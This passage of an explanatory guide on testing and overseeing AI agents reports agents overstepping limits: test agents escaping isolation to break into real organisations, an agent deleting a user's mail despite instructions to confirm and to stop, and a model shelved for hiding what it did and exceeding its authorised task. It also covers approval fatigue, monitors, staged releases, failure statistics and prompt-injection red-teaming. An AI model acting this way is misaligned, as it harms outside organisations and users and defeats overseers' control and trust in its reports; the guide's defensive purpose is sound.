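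Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks the origin of each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their test scenarios, and when they let it block actions, the share of harmful effects carried out by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so the monitor may perform worse in a real office. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described a related problem, in which agents did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also look for another route after a user refuses a request. A company that controls actions still has to review the project, if only to decide which data should never reach which recipients.

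### Limits that need no judgement

Ordinary software can enforce several simple controls on an agent's actions, such as narrow permissions that expire quickly. A credential stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day credential and 30 minutes for a one-hour credential. But at 6,000 refunds a day, the retailer's agent issues about 125 in 30 minutes, and a thief might issue far more. The retailer therefore also needs to limit the rate and size of refunds. With a 50-dollar maximum per refund and the agent's usual pace as a ceiling, the thief could take about 6,250 dollars in those 30 minutes.

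Spending limits work better against large losses than against small repeated errors. Suppose the average refund is 80 dollars and the agent normally pays out 480,000 dollars a day. The misapplied clause that adds 40 dollars to one refund in ten would raise that total by 24,000 dollars, or 5%. A daily limit set 10% above the normal total would not stop it. The retailer would have to find the error by checking a sample of refunds against the policy.

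Another control is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its service and classed 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask for approval about eight times. Claude classified each action separately, and software engineering accounted for almost half the sample. The share will be much higher for a refund agent, because nearly everything it does ends in a payment.

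The retailer can shrink that share by making more steps reversible. It could hold refunds for a day before paying them, or have the agent move records to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. Isenberg advises boards to ask whether the company has a real rollback plan, and says the decision to shut off an agent can't be manual because agents work too fast. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the software hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

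All these limits have to be enforced outside the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### How carefully people approve

When software can't decide, companies usually ask a person, which is the weakest control. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of the requests they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

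To test whether people refuse dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic published the result to justify removing the prompts from its product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

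Reports from ordinary use support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups.

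Yan's experiment suggests that people do better with few prompts and plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those overreaching actions. Much of what they let through was mild. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third also let it read their private messages or bank transactions.

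Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Yan added participants to this group after the first random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. All the groups reported a high sense of control, which is a reason not to judge an approval process by whether its users feel in control.

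In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that learns from past approvals may therefore learn to allow actions that users approved only because they were tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's accuracy and the safety and possible consequences of each step. They can do this only if they can see what the agent is doing without relying on its own account.

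### What reduces approval fatigue

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire, and finds that sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic's refusal rates give a rough idea of how large the effect is. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, five of them dangerous. A person who sees all 500 will refuse about 0.3 of the five on average. If software picks out the 20 riskiest actions and these include four of the dangerous ones, the person will refuse about 0.7. That is more than twice as many, even though the person never sees the fifth, but on average more than four of the five dangerous actions are still not refused.

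Asking people to approve something larger than a single command, such as a plan, may help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably a matter of taste rather than safety, but they do show that users read the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, also lists letting people edit a proposed action, marking irreversible steps, and redirecting an agent partway through a task.

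Better information also helps. Hossain and colleagues showed the same requests to 80 volunteers through four different screens, with 20 people per screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
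| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since its interval runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The best screen still let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests and took twice as long as the plain one, so it would be practical for a few important decisions but not for 6,000 refunds.

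Anthropic has mostly stopped asking people to approve actions. Its automatic mode uses another AI model to check actions that look risky, and on 22 October 2026 the company said this mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans. The check blocked 937 dangerous commands, or 89% of those the testers saw, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total blocked to 943.

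The check does worse on subtler cases. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted, often because it wrongly treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic says the check doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The check is also an AI system that can fail, so a company that relies on it should review it too.

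People may watch an agent without approving each step. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. Interrupting works far better for a coding agent, whose half-finished edits a user can discard, than for a refund agent, which can send a payment in a second.

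### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that AI agents in their safety tests had broken into real organisations' systems. The tests measured how well the models could hack, and the companies had believed the agents could reach only imaginary targets.

OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident, in July, described a "highly isolated environment" with network access only for installing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the isolation had already failed in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for each other on an internal server and reached the internet through it. One team noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring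 tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed.

By 8 July, the agents had internet access again, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, apparently looking for ways to pass their test. METR (2026), which investigated independently, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the intruders, according to FedScoop, and found that the only customer content they reached was five datasets related to hacking tests. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. It has since quarantined the main model involved, delayed large training runs, tightened isolation and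 limits on internet access, and used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning.

OpenAI had at least three chances to reassess the tests, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, something had happened that the tests' isolation should have prevented. In July, staff repaired the fault they could see but still assumed the tests were contained.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the access open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred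 rows of live data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the review. It says it will monitor test transcripts more widely and check its suppliers more rigorously. The earliest incident dated from April, so the tests had run for about three months on a false assumption. Incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a trial of 300 similar runs would have had only a 1.3% chance of including such a run. An engineer could have found the fault without more runs by trying to open a web page from inside the test environment.

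### Which tier would these cases have had?

Anthropic writes that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". A company calls a trial an "internal test" based on where it expects the effects to stay, or a "pilot" based on how many people it expects to involve. But the consequences depend on what the agent can actually reach and how capable it is.

The same problem arises in ordinary work. Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour includes cases where they deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter the structure of a live database. In a later case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, but the automatic check blocked it. The table applies the earlier schemes to the hacking tests, as the companies understood them beforehand, and to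 a coding agent that uses an engineer's own account. The placements are interpretations of each scheme's rules, since none of the designers has classified these cases.

| Scheme | Hacking test, believed to be isolated | Coding agent on an engineer's account |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | Possibly "trust but verify", as a familiar use with known safeguards | "Trust but verify", for the same reason |
| Gartner | Top level, because nobody approves each step | "Act with approval", until the user turns off the prompts |
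| EU AI Act | Not a listed high-risk use | Not a listed high-risk use |
| Authority ladder | Middle level, because the environment is closed | Top level, if the account reaches live systems |
| ARC | Tier 3, because nobody oversees it in real time | Tier 3, because some actions are irreversible |

Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, when one set had 40 exercises, and its models have become much better at hacking since. A reviewer who looked only at what had changed in the test would have been misled, because it was the same kind of exercise with a newer model. Gartner's scheme would have done better, since its top level requires continuous monitoring, enforced limits and automatic stops. ARC would also have flagged both cases, though it flags most agents.

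The authority ladder puts the hacking test too low only because it relies on a wrong fact about what the agent can reach. It places the test correctly if a network test, rather than the project team's description, establishes what the agent can reach. The coding agent needs a similar check of everything the engineer's account can change.

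## How an agent is validated before and during release

An engineer can establish what an agent can reach by testing its account and network access. Testing whether the agent does its job well is harder, because the result depends on which cases the testers choose, how often they run each one and what they count as a failure. The retailer's refund agent is a convenient example because anyone with the returns policy can check a refund.

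### Setting up the test

The retailer first writes down the task and its limits: which policy applies, how much the agent may pay, what it must check before paying and which cases it must pass to a person. The wording is precise enough if two people working separately would grade the same refund the same way. An instruction such as "refund where reasonable" is too vague to meet this standard.

Vague instructions also make an agent less consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer desktop. When the instructions were rewritten to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that an agent based on GPT-5 completed on all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. The extra detail came from the scripts that grade the tasks, which real users don't have, but a retailer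 can give its agent similar detail, such as the returns policy.

Test cases should come from real work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests using past user requests or beta testers, people who try a product before its release. The retailer could draw 3,000 refund requests at random from the past year, rather than just the past month, because returns in June differ from returns after Christmas. Past requests leave out anything new, such as a product line that hasn't launched, so testers should also write cases for the failures they fear most. They should report the results on those cases separately, because a combined failure rate wouldn't show how often the agent fails on either kind of case.

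Someone also has to check that the recorded answers are right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service tasks. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. A retailer's past refunds will contain clerks' mistakes too, and an agent that follows the policy will seem to fail on those cases.

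The agent then works through the cases in a copy of the retailer's systems, where it can issue refunds without moving money. The copy should have the defects of the original, including slow responses and badly named fields. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, most models coped well. The models differed much more in how they handled requests that had been reworded without changing their meaning. In the OSWorld tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61% of tasks on all three attempts, and cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered that share to 56%. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a copy that looks artificial may give misleading results.

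Testers grade both the end state and the steps that led to it, because an agent can make a correct payment after skipping a fraud check. Ordinary code can check whether the right amount reached the right account and whether any other record changed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends combining such code with AI judges for qualities that code can't measure, such as politeness. AI judges make mistakes, so people have to grade some of the same cases. Li and colleagues extend their method so that testers can use a cheap AI judge for part of the grading and keep the statistical guarantee.

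### Why an average success rate misleads

Suppose two agents each handle 90% of test refunds correctly. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every kind of refund. Agent B always gets nine kinds right and the tenth, gift card refunds, wrong. The retailer can use agent B if staff handle gift card refunds. This wouldn't work for agent A, because any refund might fail.

Testers can tell the two apart by running each case several times. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding on every one of *k* attempts is:

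pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Agent A has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts at any task. Agent B has a 100% chance on nine kinds of task and no chance on the tenth, which averages 90%. Testers therefore have to calculate this chance for each task and then average the results. Both agents have an overall success rate of 90%, so raising that rate to the fifth power would give 59% for both.

Developers often report a more flattering measure, pass@*k*, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. It has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times. Pass@*k* is useful to a programmer who can run an agent repeatedly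 and keep the best result, but a possible success on another attempt doesn't help a customer who received the wrong refund.

The two measures differ widely in practice. The GPT-5 agent in the OSWorld tests solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.5% on all five, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and nearly always failed others, much like agent B.

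Bjarnason and colleagues also ran each agent ten times through the full set. The best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, and scores still varied at a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. A retailer that tested two suppliers' agents once each and chose between them because of a three-point difference might be choosing by luck.

Other failures recur on every run. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical work in several stages. For one type of task, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at the same task. The best agent did so on 11% of those tasks. One of the 13 used GPT-6 Astra, so this isn't only a problem of older models. Running such a task again wouldn't help, so the organisation should not assign it to the agent.

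A handful of trials can't show whether an agent will succeed many times in a row. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates that an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials has a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row. It counts the 45 ways to choose eight of the ten trials, only one of which contains no failure. The simpler method of raising 80% to the eighth power gives 17%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the counting method is right on average over many evaluations, while the simpler method tends to be too high. But the counting method gives 20% for nine successes in ten and 100% for ten, so ten trials are too few for a reliable estimate.

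#### More attempts or more tasks

Running the same tasks more often is cheaper than writing new ones, but it answers a narrower question. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is:

*τ*²/*M* + *q*/(*NM*)

Here *τ*² measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and *q* measures the random variation in a single attempt. More attempts reduce only the term that contains *q*. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 7.3 points, but a tester who treated the 400 results as 400 separate tasks would have reported 2.5 points. The formula assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the work, and more attempts can't correct a sample that leaves out, for example, tasks involving gift cards.

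An agent's average success rate can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested a model on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings, before and after further training. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls are noise, since only 46 of the 97 changes in either direction were statistically significant. A retailer that replaces its agent's model should still compare the two versions case by case, because the new one may get some refunds wrong that the old one got right.

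Averages also treat all failures as equal, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time might cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. In their airline tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, and less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on general assistant tasks. The study used one software set-up for each of its two task sets, so other agents may do better or worse, and it relied on an AI judge to identify violations.

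#### Errors over many steps

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step can still make mistakes on many tasks. If a refund takes 20 independent steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete about 82% of refunds without a mistake (0.99^20). At 6,000 cases a day, the retailer would have nearly 1,100 refunds with at least one mistake. To complete 99% of refunds without a mistake, the agent would have to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

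Real agents may do better than this calculation suggests. They can notice and correct mistakes, and if mistakes cluster in a few cases, more of the other cases will have none. Testers should therefore measure how often complete refunds succeed, and use the results for individual steps to find where refunds go wrong.

### What a clean record proves about rare failures

Suppose the refund agent handles *n* independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

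*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 60 failures a day for the retailer. Even after the 30,000 clean runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent could make up to about 220 serious errors a year. The retailer can accept that if a typical failure costs 40 dollars, but not if each one could empty the account.

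A strict statistical test will delay some agents that deserve approval, especially if it allows no failures. Suppose an agent fails on average once in 30,000 cases, which makes it three times safer than the retailer requires. It has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 test cases without a failure. Allowing one failure in about 47,000 cases gives the same 95% assurance and would pass about 53% of such agents.

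Testers can invalidate the calculation by rerunning a failed test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through a 300-case test without a failure. If the team reruns the test with fresh cases after each failed test, without changing the agent, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 tries is 64%. If the team does change the agent, the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the 300 because they were runs of a different agent.

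#### The assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent. If a fault depends on the kind of case, running ten cases 30 times each amounts to ten tests, and the retailer can only rule out a fault that affects more than 26% of cases. The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, but tests on June's returns are weak evidence of how the agent will handle January's. It also assumes that the agent doesn't change after testing and that the graders notice every failure.

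These assumptions do not hold against an adversary. If one message in 100,000 would cause the agent to pay a stranger, ordinary customers may never write it, but an attacker who finds the wording can use it every time.

#### Failures nobody has seen

So far the calculation has treated failures as one category. A team may accept a known failure that it can catch, such as refunds in the wrong currency, but still worry about kinds it hasn't seen. Li and colleagues start from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal an observer sees belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. Suppose 1,000 test refunds reveal 12 kinds of failure, five of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next refund reveals a new kind is then 0.5%.

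Testers usually check results as they go and stop when the results look good enough, which invalidates a bound designed for a fixed number of tests. Li and colleagues' bound remains valid whenever testers stop, so a team can set a limit, such as 0.1%, and test until the bound falls below it. Their basic method assumes that test cases arrive as they would in real use, and they extend it to tests that differ from real use in known ways. The bound covers only how often a new failure would appear, not whether it would be a misspelt name or a mistaken payment of 50,000 dollars.

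*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for predicting rare failures before they occur. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model produces a particular bad response, even if it hasn't done so yet. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which allowed them to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This could save a lot of testing, but testers must already know which behaviour they are looking for, so they still need to search for unfamiliar failures.

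The agent's freedom to retry also affects how much assurance testers can draw from a record of failed attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers divide the task into four stages and let the agent try each stage ten times from a prepared starting point, and it fails every time. The paper then estimates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the test results support at least 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress after a failure.

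The difference arises because an agent that keeps its progress needs to succeed only once at each stage, while an agent that starts over needs four successes in a row. An organisation can therefore make a clean test record stronger evidence by limiting retries and clearing an agent's saved work after a failure. The result still depends on the untested assumption that the agent never has a better chance of success in real use than it had from the prepared starting points.

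### Running beside staff, then releasing in stages

An agent that passes in the copy should next run in shadow mode, deciding the same cases as the staff. At 6,000 cases a day, the retailer could collect 30,000 cases in five days. Grading them all would take a lot of work, but reviewers can focus on the cases where the agent and the staff disagree. If they disagree on 3%, reviewers need to examine only 900 cases. This would miss cases where the agent and the clerk made the same mistake, so reviewers should also check a random sample of agreements.

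Shadow mode can't show how customers respond to the agent. If the agent would have asked for a receipt and the clerk didn't, the rest of the conversation may differ from the one the agent would have had. To see how customers respond, the retailer needs to let the agent handle some live refunds, and it can do so in stages that each risk only a little more than the last. The sizes below are invented.

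| Stage | Size | Who pays | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 3,000 past cases, 300 of them run ten times | Nobody | No serious error, and no kind of refund that often fails |
| Shadow mode | 30,000 live cases | Staff | No serious error in the agent's decisions |
| Supervised release | 300 refunds of up to 50 dollars | The agent, after a person approves | Few rejections, and a successful practice at stopping the agent |
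| Limited release | 3,000 refunds of up to 50 dollars | The agent | Ordinary errors no more common than among staff |
| Full release | 6,000 cases a day, within fixed limits | The agent | Daily checks continue |

The retailer could lose at most 150,000 dollars in refunds during the limited release, if software outside the agent enforces the cap. The retailer should write down the conditions before the stage begins, because a manager who has promised a launch date can easily explain away one bad refund.

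The conditions for stopping a release matter as much as the conditions for continuing it. Suppose staff check 200 random refunds a day and normally find about two errors. The retailer could pause the agent whenever they find seven or more. Chance alone would trigger a pause only once or twice a year. If the agent misapplied a clause in one refund out of ten, the sample would contain about 20 errors, so staff would almost certainly catch the problem on the first day. The checks would take three or four clerks each day. This rule won't catch a rare, large loss, which the spending limits have to contain.

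A person or program also has to act on the alarm quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. In two and a half hours, the retailer's agent would issue about 625 refunds, worth 50,000 dollars at the usual average refund.

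### A release that OpenAI stopped

Eight days after that incident, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was a different model from the one that reached the chatbot. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

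These faults are in the steps the agent took and in its account of them. The model was better than its predecessor in some respects, including being less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", giving up when a task gets difficult. It would probably have scored higher on a test that graded only finished work. But persistence becomes a problem when the obstacle is a permission the agent doesn't have. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

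The decision shows that tests can change a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Jain said the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the press accounts don't name the evaluations or give scores, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell or whether a slightly smaller problem would also have stopped the release.

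Comparison with a predecessor is also a relative standard. GPT-6 Astra, the version that OpenAI released, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, according to Mint. If each version only has to match the last one, an old fault can pass every time. The retailer should compare each new version of its agent with fixed limits as well as with the old version.

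### How much evidence each tier needs

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) describes a framework in which the evidence required depends on the agent's risk tier. It has six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has a list of required documents and a gate, a set of conditions the agent must meet before the team moves on. If the agent fails at a gate, the team returns to the previous phase.

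In the design phase, for example, the team must produce a table of the agent's tool permissions and have suitable reviewers approve it. The agent can leave evaluation only when it has no unresolved critical failures and the person responsible has accepted the remaining risks in writing. Before deployment, staged tests must succeed, monitoring must be running, and the team must have procedures for handling incidents and undoing the release. Changes to the model, tools, policy or environment trigger a reassessment.

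Syed and colleagues use four tiers, based on the likely consequences of failure.

| Tier | Examples | Evidence and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Healthcare, critical infrastructure | Formal safety analysis, independent red-teaming, approval by a regulator where the law requires it, and a person who can intervene before harm becomes irreversible |
| High | Deploying code, managing financial accounts | Extensive structured testing and documented oversight |
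| Moderate | Research assistance, scheduling | Standard automated tests and monitoring |
| Low | Finding information, drafts that people review | A short self-assessment |

The worked example is an agent that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. It can only write drafts, and a doctor must approve each note, but it is in the critical tier because a diagnosis missing from a note could harm the patient. Testers give it ambiguous conversations, rare conditions and patients who switch between two languages. At first, doctors review every note. Later, the hospital checks a sample of notes for accuracy and treats heavy editing by doctors as a warning sign.

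That warning can miss errors, because doctors can correct a wrong dose on the page but may not notice that the agent left out a symptom mentioned 20 minutes earlier. If doctors start approving notes without checking them, edits will also fall and the agent will seem to improve. The hospital would need someone to compare a sample of notes with the original conversations.

Syed and colleagues say that nobody has tested their framework in practice. The framework also leaves the organisation to set the thresholds an agent must meet to pass a gate, which are the hardest numbers to choose and determine how strict the gate is. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, and raising them as the agent gains autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to somebody who checks its work,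 but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

The table below combines these ideas for the retailer's summariser and its refund agent. The quantities are illustrative, and a company should adjust them to its own losses. The project team would take about a day to test the summariser and could still get approval within hours of submitting the tests.

| Evidence | Low-tier pilot: the summariser | High-tier agent: the refund agent |
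|---|---|---|
| Task and limits | A short statement of the use, data, users and end date | The policy, payment limits, required checks and forbidden actions, precise enough for two graders to agree |
| Access | Proof that its account can only read cases | Tests of everything its account and network can reach, with limits enforced by separate software |
| Test cases | 30 recent cases | 3,000 random cases from a full year, with separate results for feared failures |
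| Repeated runs | Three summaries of each of five cases, to see how much they vary | Ten runs of each of 300 cases, with results for each kind of refund |
| Grading | Two staff members look for errors and omissions | Code checks the end state, while people and an AI judge check the steps |
| Rare failures | 30 clean cases, which exclude an error rate above about 10% | 30,000 shadow cases without a serious error, or 47,000 with at most one |
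| Hostile input | A few cases with planted instructions | Red-teaming by people outside the project |
| Release | A fixed group of users until the end date | Supervised, limited and full stages, with written conditions for each |
| Stopping | A named person who can switch it off | Automatic stops, and a practised procedure for undoing refunds |
| After a change | The same 30 cases again | A case-by-case comparison with the old version, then another supervised stage |

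## What red-teaming of agents finds and what it cannot prove

Red-teamers test how the refund agent responds to an attacker, which the retailer's 30,000 shadow cases can't test. They can prove that an agent is breakable by breaking it once, but they can't prove that it is unbreakable. The success rates they publish are also easy to misread.

### Setting up an exercise

Testers start by listing who might attack and what they might want. The refund agent has access to a payment account and customers' personal data. A customer might want money that the policy doesn't allow, a stranger might want other people's addresses, and an employee might want to change the policy document that the agent reads. If the testers forget the employee, they will trust the policy document and never plant anything in it.

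The team then agrees in writing which systems the testers and the agent may touch, and runs the exercise in a copy with no route to live systems. An engineer has to check that no route exists, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations, though the blogger Simon Willison points out that AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

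The retailer also has to decide what the testers know and how long they may try. Testers who have read the agent's instructions will probably find more faults than testers who haven't, and 2,000 attempts will find more faults than 20 attempts. The effort testers needed can also be a useful result. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government release from December 2025, the time AISI's testers took to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though they could still get round every system they tested.

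The team also has to define a successful attack, for example as "the account paid more than the policy allows". Testers should then rate how severe each successful attack would be in live use, based on the money or people affected and whether staff could undo the harm. Without these ratings, finding 20 ways to make the agent rude will seem more important than finding one way to empty the account.

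After developers repair a fault, testers should repeat the old attack and then look for new ones, because the repair may block only the old wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that newer attacks have easily beaten defences once reported to have a 0% attack success rate.

Adding a warning to the agent's instructions often does little to fix a vulnerability. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested models against planted text that tampers with their task. A prompt-based defence lowered the attack success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It made no difference for Kimi K2.5.

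### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large contests in which members of the public attacked agents for prize money. Both used simulated tools, so nobody lost real money or data.

| | 2025 contest | Contest published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
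| Successes | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| What counted as success | The agent broke a stated policy | In most scenarios, the agent did the harmful act and its reply hid it |
| Who judged | An AI judge, with people hearing appeals | Code checked the act and an AI model scored the reply |

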